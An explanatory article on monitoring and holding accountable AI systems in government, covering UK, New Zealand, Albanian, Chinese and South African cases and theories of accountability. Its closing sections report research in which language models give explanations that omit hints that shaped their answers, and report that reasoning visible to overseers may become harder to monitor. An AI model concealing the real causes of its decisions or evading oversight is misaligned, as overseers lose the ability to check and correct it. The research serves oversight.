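# Monitoring and removing AI systems that hold administrative roles in government

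## What AI systems do in public administration

Public agencies use AI systems to answer citizens' questions, summarise files for staff, choose which claims to inspect and, in some countries, continue or stop payments. In Albania, one such system has the title of minister. An AI system is all the software in use, made up of the model that turns an input into an answer or a score, the data it draws on and the rules around it. The agency is the public body that uses the system and makes or issues the decision, and the supplier is the company that builds, hosts or licenses the system or its model. Officials and journalists use the word AI loosely, and many well-documented government systems called AI contain no machine learning, only rules or simple statistics.

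### Roles, by how much the system decides

Some systems only give information. The UK's Government Digital Service launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 with the post *Answers in seconds, 24/7*. The system takes a question in everyday language and writes an answer from about 80,000 pages of official guidance. It runs on Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic. The Government Digital Service reported in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that accuracy had risen from 76% in its earliest measurement to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question. GOV.UK Chat cannot refuse a claim, but a person who gets a wrong answer may decide not to make one.

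Some AI systems draft documents that officials use to make decisions. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation that condenses the transcript of an asylum interview for the caseworker who will decide the claim. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o and dates the full rollout to April 2026. That month the minister responsible, Alex Norris, told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must still read all the evidence (*Asylum*, Parallel Parliament). In the Home Office's pilot, the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. However, 9% of the summaries were so inaccurate or incomplete that the Home Office had to exclude them from the pilot, according to official documents cited in Computing's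 *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*.

Scoring and ranking systems help staff decide which cases to look at. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps to pick which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, get a detailed review. Staff decide what happens to the claim after that, as IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. In a written answer in October 2026, which UK Parliament published as *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, the department uses a similar technique to flag child maintenance payments that may be about to break down, and it estimates that early contact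 keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears. A wrong flag does more harm in the Universal Credit trial, where it can put a blameless claimant through an intrusive review, than in child maintenance, where it wastes little more than some staff time.

New Zealand has gone furthest of these examples. In a disclosure statement on the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), its Ministry of Social Development defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement in making the decision". The ministry must check most of its benefits at least once a year. The system continues a payment if the claimant confirms that the information on file is correct, and suspends it if the claimant does not reply in time. Some files go to staff first, including those of certain claimants who have declared no change of circumstances for three years. The law took effect on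 1 July 2026, according to *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), by the campaign group CCS Disability Action.

Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, explains in *Modernising our processes* that this system applies set criteria where no discretion is required. The system does not use machine learning. But the ministry's own *Regulatory Impact Statement* on automated decision making in the welfare system concedes that the ministry was already automating some processes that contain discretionary decisions. Volume is a large part of automation's appeal. RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, reported the ministry's estimate that paying the winter energy supplement by hand would occupy 600 staff for two months.

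A system's role can change without any change to the software. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, pasted descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. DOGE then adopted the answers wholesale and ended more than 1,400 grants. People formally made the decisions, but in practice the chatbot's answers determined them. A federal court found the terminations unconstitutional in May 2026.

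### Rules, trained models and language models

An AI system's role determines how much harm an error can do, while the kind of error to expect depends more on the technique the system uses.

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote, such as "if the claimant has not replied by the deadline, suspend the payment." Given the same facts, it always produces the same result. A rule that misstates the law therefore fails for every claimant who meets its conditions, so an investigator who proves one error can use it to find the others. A correct rule can also produce a wrong result from wrong data, such as an old address.

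A statistical model gets its rule from past cases. Developers assemble old claims with known outcomes, and an algorithm works out how much weight to give each feature (age of the claim, changes in income and so on) so that the score best separates claims with errors from those without. The model then computes a score for each new claim, and the agency sets the cut-off above which staff review the claim. The model does badly on cases unlike its data, such as claimants with a form of employment that barely existed when the developers collected the files. If investigators used to check one group more than others, they found more errors there, and a model trained on those records will flag that group more often. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab, cited by IBTimes UK, said that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the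 UK.

A large language model learns from huge quantities of text and writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from the likely continuations. Suppliers usually leave some randomness in that choice, so the same question can get different answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, using requests under nine real policies, mostly refund and insurance terms but also the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief. One author wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. A current model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged each request four times, and it approved 65 of them in some tries and denied them in others.

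The same study showed how much the model's decisions depend on the material supplied with each request. The researchers placed three near-identical past cases beside each of the 65 requests, then changed only the recorded decisions on those past cases from "deny" to "approve". Approvals rose by about 42 percentage points. An agency that gives a language model its old decisions may therefore cause it to repeat old mistakes.

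Turning off a model's deliberate randomness makes its answers more consistent but not identical, because the order in which computers carry out their arithmetic can differ slightly from run to run. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 disputes on which US appeal judges had split and put each one to three models 20 times with the randomness turned off. The share of questions with conflicting answers ranged from 10.6% to 50.4%, depending on the model. Those models are now old, and the questions were chosen to be hard. On school-level mathematics problems, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that only 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changed between two identical runs. More troubling, an expert who read pairs of contradictory answers from the legal study found no unsound analysis in any of them, so a caseworker who sees only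 one such answer has no sign that another run might contradict it.

People are inconsistent too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that when deciding whether to release defendants on a personal bond, most judges decided pairs of similar cases the same way only 60% to 80% of the time. The cases were not identical, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for language models, but it would be wrong to hold a language model to a standard of perfect consistency that no office meets.

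### Why testing before launch is not enough

Agencies commonly test a system in a pilot, a trial limited in scale and time that is meant to inform a decision about wider use. A good pilot shows how the system performed with one version of the model, on particular cases and with particular staff, but all of these can change afterwards. Drift is a fall or shift in performance caused by changes in the cases, the data or the model since testing.

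Cases change when people's circumstances change or a legislature amends a benefit. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading consumer chatbots every day for ten weeks and found that they sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built a test of 22,066 questions and model answers from the UK government's website, and they warn that policy changes will make the test outdated too.

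Staff also change how they work as they use these tools. The Home Office requires caseworkers to read the whole asylum file, and it reported after its pilot that the tool made reviewing transcripts quicker. Testing the summaries cannot show whether caseworkers will still open the transcripts after a year of mostly adequate summaries.

The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat so that it can switch to newer models. This is sensible, but it means the 90% accuracy figure applies only to a particular version. A chatbot's answers can also change without any public explanation. On 29 September 2026, the day it launched, the US government chatbot America.gov answered that official assessments had found no fraud on a scale that changed the 2020 election. A day later it declined to answer the same question, calling it political commentary. The Straits Times reported in *US government's new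 AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that it was unclear whether officials had altered the settings.

Some harms are too rare to show up in a trial. Across its two pilots, the Government Digital Service reviewed about 2,400 of GOV.UK Chat's answers for quality. If one answer in 10,000 contained a seriously damaging mistake, a review of that size would have about one chance in five of finding one. The app had 563,000 registered users at launch (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). If each of them asked one question, about 56 would receive an answer with such a mistake.

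AI systems in government therefore need monitoring, which means checking their performance and effects repeatedly while they are in use. US federal guidance includes monitoring in a system's life cycle. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the GAO, the congressional audit office, lists stages that run from "initiated" through development and testing to "operation and maintenance", when the agency monitors performance, and finally "retired". An agency that finds a fault can repair the system while it runs, suspend its use for a time, or remove it from use. A court or a parliament may force a suspension or removal.

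### One benefit claim, from question to appeal

Ana is an invented claimant in an invented country whose welfare agency uses every kind of system described above. She is a care worker, and her employer pays her every four weeks, so one calendar month each year has two paydays.

A claimant might first ask an agency's chatbot whether she earns too much to claim. If it wrongly answers that she does, she might not apply, and the agency would then have no claim file in which to find the mistake. The chatbot's record of the exchange may not last long either. GOV.UK Chat keeps a user's history for 90 days and its logs for 12 months, according to *Government launches AI chatbot* by Which?, the consumer organisation. Outsiders sometimes catch such errors. When GOV.UK Chat launched, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked it about a pay rise from £99,000, and it answered that tax-free childcare had no upper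 income limit. Parents actually lose it at £100,000, as LBC reported in *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*.

Ana applies anyway, and a second system scans her form for mistakes. *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that US states are buying such tools to check food-benefit applications before they pay. The system flags the file. If it also corrects an entry, only a copy of the original form will show what Ana wrote, and Ana and the clerk who takes in the form are best placed to object.

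Next a trained model scores the claim. Ana's double payday looks like a jump in income, so the score passes the cut-off and the claim goes to review. The agency should now hold the score, the cut-off, the model version and the input data, but Ana sees none of these. The DWP says it must keep some of its model's criteria confidential. The reviewer, a member of staff who checks the model's output, cannot tell from one flagged claim whether the model flags people like Ana too often, but an analyst with the results of many reviews could.

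In a telephone interview, Ana explains how her employer pays her. A language model summarises the call for the caseworker but leaves out the explanation. The transcript and summary are both on file, but only someone who reads them together can see the omission, and the Home Office pilot found that its summaries lacked references to the source. Staff do report faulty tools. Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported a congresswoman's account that employees at the US veterans' department had said claims technology was giving them incorrect information.

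The decision comes from a fixed rule that adds up all wages received in the calendar month. Two of Ana's paydays fall in the same month, which puts her over the limit, so the system refuses the claim. It records the inputs, the version of the rule and the result. A technician who inspected that record would find no fault, because the software worked as programmed. Ana can spot the error if the letter states the income figure, and it helps if she knows that no person made the calculation. New Zealand's benefits service promises to tell people when it uses automated decision-making, and the standard in the New Zealand Gazette requires the ministry to publish which decisions it automates and to name a contact for complaints.

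Ana appeals. An official compares her payslips with the refusal, finds the second payday and grants the benefit. To learn why the claim went wrong, the official would also need the transcript, the summary and the rule as it stood on the day of the refusal. An agency that overwrites old versions of the rule cannot supply it. The appeal corrects only Ana's claim. The same rule applies to every other claimant on four-weekly pay in a month with two paydays, and most of them may never appeal. For their claims to be corrected, somebody has to report the pattern to the people who maintain the rule, perhaps the appeals official or an adviser who has seen several such letters. Until they correct it, the agency can suspend the automated calculation and have staff work out the income by hand.

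## How officials answer for decisions, and how an AI system differs

Ana's appeal won her the benefit, but nobody has yet had to answer for the refusal. Officials normally have to answer for their decisions, and scholars of government call this accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, a person or body such as a superior, court, auditor or parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

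Bovens kept the definition narrow so that researchers could establish whether an official is subject to accountability. An agency that publishes data about its work is transparent but not necessarily accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the data. Accountability also requires possible consequences, though they need not be formal. Without them, the actor is only volunteering information. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still secure redress, and bad publicity can end a career, as it did for the former European commissioner Edith Cresson.

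### A caseworker and an AI system before the same forum

If a caseworker had refused Ana's claim after adding up her wages for the calendar month, the caseworker would have had to give reasons, probably in the refusal letter, and would have known this while reading the file. An AI system can supply material for such an explanation. In Ana's case, the fixed rule left a record that fully explains how the refusal came about. A trained model can list the features that raised a score, but the list does not justify treating Ana that way. A language model can write plausible reasons on request, but researchers have to test whether those reasons match what produced the answer. None of these systems has a duty to explain. Somebody has to configure the software to keep a log, and if the log is missing, that person or the agency is at fault.

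An appeal tribunal could then ask the caseworker whether the second payday was visible in the file, and why they did not phone about it. The caseworker may remember the case or have notes, and risks punishment for lying. With an AI system, an investigator can use an altered-case test, running the same file again with one fact changed to see whether the result changes. Moving one of Ana's paydays into the next month would turn the refusal into an award and reveal the fault. This test can be more reliable than a witness, provided that the agency kept the version that made the decision. A language model can also answer questions, but it generates a new answer each time and has no memory of the original decision beyond the records that someone gives it.

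The tribunal can find the refusal unlawful regardless of who or what produced it, but it cannot find software careless or dishonest, because those findings depend on what somebody knew and intended. It can criticise only the conduct of the people who designed, bought, tested or ran the system.

A superior can reprimand a caseworker, hold back a promotion or, after a hearing, order a dismissal. A recruit on probation can lose the job more easily. An agency can also suspend or remove an AI system. This has an advantage over dismissal, because software has no right to a hearing and a corrected rule applies to every later claim at once. But disciplining an official also makes other officials more careful and shows the person who was wronged that the state takes the matter seriously. The threat of replacement doesn't change how a fixed rule processes files, so deterrence works only if the consequences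 reach people, such as the agency's managers or the owners of a supplier that could lose its contract.

An AI system therefore cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense, but the agency using it can, since the definition allows for organisations. The agency may still be unable to explain what its system did.

### Who is to blame when software decides

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that blaming people for what a machine did can be unjust. On the traditional view, a person is responsible for a machine's behaviour if they can predict and control it. A manufacturer answers for a defect, and an operator who ignores the manual answers for misuse. A machine that learns from data can behave in ways neither could have foreseen, and then nobody else is left to blame. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that no one is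 responsible for some of what they do.

This applies to less of government than it might seem. A person wrote the rule that counts Ana's wages by calendar month, and could have foreseen that some employers pay every four weeks. The difficulty with a fixed rule is finding out who wrote it.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, examines how the Netherlands handled student grants and traffic fines with software that used no machine learning. Officials had once judged these cases themselves. Later they typed details into screens that limited their choices, and eventually the software decided most cases. The remaining staff built the system, managed it or answered the public's questions. Discretion, the freedom to choose how the law applies, had moved from caseworkers to the designers who turned the statute into code.

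If the law in Ana's case refers only to "monthly income", a designer has to choose between the calendar month and, say, an average over the year. That choice settles thousands of claims and so resembles legislation, yet the designer may work for a subcontractor that no parliamentary committee has heard of. A tribunal may question the caseworker, who did not make the choice.

The caseworker may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone, in an article of that name (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take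 over suddenly, with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and public accounts concentrated on their errors. A reviewer who approves hundreds of recommendations a week is in a similar position, because the reviewer will have signed off on any bad ones.

Matthias feared that nobody would be to blame, while Elish found that somebody usually is blamed, often a person with little control over the outcome. Both problems can occur in the same case, because an inquiry that cannot reach the designers or understand the model can still blame the official who signed the decision.

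In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Madalina Busuioc, a scholar of public administration, found that algorithms weaken each of Bovens's stages. Forums lack information because complex models are hard to interpret and suppliers protect them as trade secrets. A forum that does not understand a system cannot ask good questions about it and has a poor basis for judging anyone. The agency may be no better informed. Busuioc argued that for high-stakes decisions, agencies should prefer models that people can interpret directly over opaque models with explanations added afterwards. If an agency bought an opaque model when an interpretable one would have done the job, it chose to be unable to explain itself, and a forum can hold it to account for that choice.

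### Three replies, and decisions that no person understood

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold AI systems to a standard no official meets. Nobody can inspect a caseworker's brain, and psychologists have long known that people often misreport the causes of their own choices. A tired official may refuse a claim because of a bad impression and write respectable reasons afterwards. As the bail figures above showed, judges often decide similar cases differently, and each may give a justification that looks sound.

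This is a good reply to anyone who demands complete access to a model's inner workings. But stated reasons are useful even when they don't accurately describe how the official reached the decision. An official who writes that Ana's income was over the limit commits to a reason that a tribunal can check against her payslips and the next claimant can cite. If no person understood the decision, an official who signs the reasons cannot defend them under questioning.

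An official who knows nothing about the model can still read the payslips, apply the limit and reach a conclusion. The reasons are then the official's own, and the model's opacity hardly matters. A risk score is different because it rests on a statistical pattern across many files. If a claimant asks why the agency chose their claim for review out of 10,000, the official cannot find the answer by reading the claimant's file. For such decisions the reply fails, unless the agency can at least show that the model selects claims accurately and fairly overall.

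Another reply is that blame for government decisions was hard to assign even before computers, because so many people contribute to each one. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson argued that officials are still responsible for what they helped to cause, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance, and that ignorance is no excuse if they should have known better.

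When many people contribute to an ordinary decision, an inquiry can collect the minutes and emails, question each participant and piece together why the decision came out as it did. With a trained model, no one chose the weights one by one, so every participant may testify honestly and the inquiry may still not find the reason for a particular score. All the participants can then plead ignorance.

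Most of that plea fails under Thompson's condition. The people involved could have known that the model would produce some bad scores, even if they could not have predicted a particular one. They chose to use it, decided how much testing was enough, and either looked at the complaints or did not. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. This seems largely right for government, as long as forums ask about the decisions to use a system and keep using it, as well as the individual case. Matthias's gap remains for harms that careful testing and monitoring would not have revealed. Governments already compensate people for some accidents that were nobody's fault, and they could do the same for these harms.

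The most legally secure reply is that the office-holder stays answerable whatever tool the office used. Ministers have long answered to parliament for letters they never read. A court can cancel Ana's refusal and order the agency to pay her without finding that anyone understood the decision or was at fault. The reply works less well for explanation, because Ana would know who must answer, but that person may be able to tell her only that the system produced the result. It also gives little guidance on punishment, since dismissing an official for an error that nobody could have detected would be unfair and would teach other officials nothing.

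### Naming a responsible person

A government can at least decide in advance who will answer for an AI system's decisions. That person needs the knowledge and control that Matthias thought responsibility requires, because someone with neither could be blamed for errors without being able to prevent further ones. In an agency, knowledge means access to error rates, complaints and the records of individual cases. Control means the power to suspend the system without first persuading the supplier or the minister who launched it.

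Senior officials have more control over an AI system but often know less about how it performs. A head of government can switch off almost anything but will not see the error logs, while a caseworker sees the errors but may have no authority to stop the software. One solution is to divide the duty explicitly. For example, a manager could answer for keeping the system in use, and a caseworker for reading the file in each case. Albania, China and South Africa have each linked people to AI systems in a different way.

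### Albania's Diella

Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's services portal. AKSHI, the national agency that runs the state's digital infrastructure, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The chatbot went live on 19 January 2025 and had recorded 972,000 interactions by that September, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The portal had also issued 36,000 documents bearing its digital seal.

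On 11 September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI system Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* reported his promise that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". Procurement is a sensitive subject in Albania, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and is under pressure from the EU to reduce corruption.

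The legal documents were more modest. President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing Rama gave the prime minister responsibility for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, in the translation published by The Independent. When journalists asked whether this violated the constitution, Begaj did not call the role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). The list of ministers did not include Diella (DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister*, 2025). On 18 September a video of the avatar played in parliament, and opposition members walked out. Rama introduced the video as part of his own speech, saying that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities (Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*).

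Rama is therefore responsible for the platform, but it is less clear who is responsible for a particular decision. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer. It also reports Rama's assurance that the government was not delegating final decisions. A year after the appointment, the news agency EFE wrote that the government had never designated a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions (El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026)). In December 2025, two Albanian civil-society organisations, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), found that the country's existing instruments on AI offered technical guidance but no clear legal duties and no mechanism for oversight or responsibility.

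In 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request from 39 members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party to strike down the passages about Diella in two presidential decrees. It ruled on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It held that technology cannot create public powers, transfer them or replace the officials who hold them, and that responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power. It added that institutions must keep the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data.

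On this reasoning, a company that loses a tender would challenge the public body that awarded the contract, and that body could not defend itself by attributing the decision to Diella. The ruling also means that the constitution's rules on who may become a minister, and on which other posts a minister may not hold, do not apply to Diella, because it is not a person. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes this part of the ruling. The software therefore has to be checked under the court's general principles instead.

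How much weight those principles carry is uncertain. The majority rejected the case on two procedural grounds. The decrees addressed only the prime minister and set no general rules that the court could review, and the members of parliament lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers. One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have relied only on the first ground. Two others, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image (24 Orë, *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”*, 2026). On 17 November, a headline from the public broadcaster still called it "Minister Diella" (Kalemi, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026).

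#### What Diella decides

There is no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender. In October 2025 an IT expert told DW that it was "just a chatbot", and the government had given no details of its training data, code or human supervision. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* sets out a larger plan described by an AKSHI official. The system would help to draft contract terms, specify who may bid, set price limits and verify documents, and human experts would approve each stage. But in September 2026 the head of the procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development. Its staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

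The four sign-offs are a sensible design, but they would also place four experts in Elish's crumple zone. Whether the experts could check the system's work depends on the task. An expert can verify a bidder's tax certificate from scratch in a few minutes, but judging whether a proposed price limit is right takes market knowledge and time. An expert who lacks either will probably accept the system's proposal.

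Corruption could also enter through the people who control the system. In December 2025 a special court placed senior AKSHI officials under precautionary measures, including house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two owners of technology companies but had not indicted any of them, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP. Later that month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors call a central figure in the group (Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026)).

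The tenders under suspicion do not include Diella's own development, and EFE found no indication that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. The case still bears on Rama's original promise, because the people who set the software's eligibility criteria may have relatives to favour, even though the software has none. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened in order to force the withdrawal of appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Losing bidders use appeals to bring an agency before a forum, and a better system for evaluating bids will not help them if they are too frightened to appeal.

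The only known lawsuit that is even loosely about Diella's own conduct concerns its appearance. The actor Anila Bisha says that a contract signed in December 2024 allowed the government to use her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year, and that nobody told her about the ministerial role. Bisha could readily identify people and organisations to sue. She is seeking €1 million from the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama, according to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. The government says the claim has no basis.

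#### Gjoni and the promise of manual audit

In November 2026 Rama said the aim was to run procurement entirely through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026). On 17 November the government presented a new model of centralised procurement, and Diella appeared in a video message. Rama announced that a second AI system, Gjoni, would soon join Diella and focus on particular procurement processes (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026)).

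Albeu reported that Rama also said the process would be "manually auditable", so anyone with concerns could follow it and check every page by hand. This is a real concession compared with the first announcement, and it would suit some of the planned tasks well. For example, a losing bidder could compare the winner's documents with the published criteria and find a missing certificate without knowing anything about the model.

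For judgements such as a price limit or a quality score, the pages would also have to include the instructions given to the model, its version, its output and any change an expert made before signing. Even the right to see a complete file would provide only transparency, which meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability. Accountability would also require a named body that can demand an explanation from the contracting authority, and some consequence if the explanation is poor. Rama's statement, as Albeu reported it, didn't cover such a body or any consequence.

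### Guardians in Futian, suspensions in South Africa

Futian, a district of the Chinese city of Shenzhen, put the responsible person much closer to the work. In February 2025 it introduced 70 "digital employees", AI systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for tasks such as checking the format of official documents and passing residents' requests to the right department. Its interim rules assign each one a human "guardian" to supervise it. The systems assist staff and have no powers of their own.

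The word "guardian" is apt in one respect, because a guardian answers for someone who cannot. Under China's Civil Code, the guardian of a child who injures someone is liable for the harm, though a court may reduce the liability if the guardian supervised properly. This gives the guardian a reason to be careful. But a parent usually knows the child well and can tell it to stop, while an official in Futian did not train DeepSeek's model and may have other duties. If the official can see the system's error record and take it offline, the arrangement gives one person both knowledge of the system and control over it, which Albania's decree does not. Without those powers, the official can be blamed for the system's errors but has little means of preventing them.

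South Africa's draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy was compiled using AI, and the question of who was responsible for it came up after it was published. The government released the draft for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it after reports that it cited academic articles that did not exist. The communications department said irresponsible use of AI tools had compromised the document, and its director-general placed two officials on precautionary suspension, TimesLIVE reported. The minister, Solly Malatsi, called the incident an "unacceptable lapse" that proved the need for vigilant human oversight.

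A few minutes in a library catalogue would have been enough to discover that a cited article was missing from the journal, so it does not matter here that language models are opaque. It is fair to ask the people who prepared the draft to answer for it, because they had both the knowledge and the control that Matthias required.

It is less clear who was at fault. A precautionary suspension keeps officials away from their posts during an investigation and is not a finding of guilt. The two officials closest to the document may not be the only ones at fault, because a draft policy normally needs approval from senior staff and a minister before a government publishes it, and any of them could have checked a reference. The investigators therefore have to establish who used the tool, who was supposed to check the citations and who approved the text.

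## Testing whether an AI system can be questioned

The South African investigators can at least interview the people who prepared the draft. To find out why an AI system produced a result, an investigator needs other methods. The investigator can ask a language model for its reasons, but its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. Rerunning the system on altered cases shows which facts change the result. The records show what the system received and returned on the day of the decision, and the code shows the instructions its developers wrote.

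### Asking a language model for its reasons

Researchers cannot look up the true reason for a model's answer, so they usually plant one. They add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method on two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they showed the models solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to answer A to the next question, and they wrote explanations that made A sound right. The planted biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations of biased answers that the researchers read, only one mentioned the bias.

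In 2025 Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without a hint and counted only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of them on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

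Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B, much like a note in a case file giving a senior colleague's opinion. In 1,908 trials with ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had less reason to mention it. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference. But when Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time.

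Mehta concluded that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. The evidence for this is weak, because the original question was still in the conversation and a model could find the hint by processing the question again. In a separate experiment, Mehta told the models to look for hints before answering, and they reported one in 68.2% of the trials that contained none. If an investigator asks a language model whether nationality affected a refusal, a yes is therefore weak evidence that it did.

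#### Private reasoning and visible answers

Reasoning models produce working as well as the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases in which one of 12 models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the working mentioned the hint but the answer did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for one version of Qwen to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026), which also tested 12 models that anyone can download, found a gap of 50 percentage points between the models that acknowledged hints in their reasoning most and least often. An agency therefore learns little from a result about language models in general. It has to test the model it uses and repeat the test after each version change.

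The agency may not have the model's reasoning at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of a model's reasoning but not the reasoning itself, and that some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. The summaries are themselves written by a model and can leave out a sentence that an appeals official needs.

A model's written reasoning may also become less useful to overseers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better basic training improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, could increase the second, as could training on text written by other models. The researchers call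 these measures imperfect proxies for whether an overseer could detect a problem by reading the reasoning, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that many properties that overseers rely on to monitor AI systems, including visible reasoning, were weakening.

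#### Explanations can still help to predict a model's decisions

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint experiments make explanations look worse than they are. Failing to mention a hint is a misleading measure, it argues, because written reasoning can reflect how a model reached its answer without naming every influence. The objection is fair, since a caseworker who lists five of the six facts behind a refusal has not invented those five, but in government the missing fact may be the one that makes the decision unlawful.

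Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried a measure that does not depend on hints. They reasoned that an accurate explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do with a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer for a second description that differed in one or two features, once without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer and once with it.

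The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

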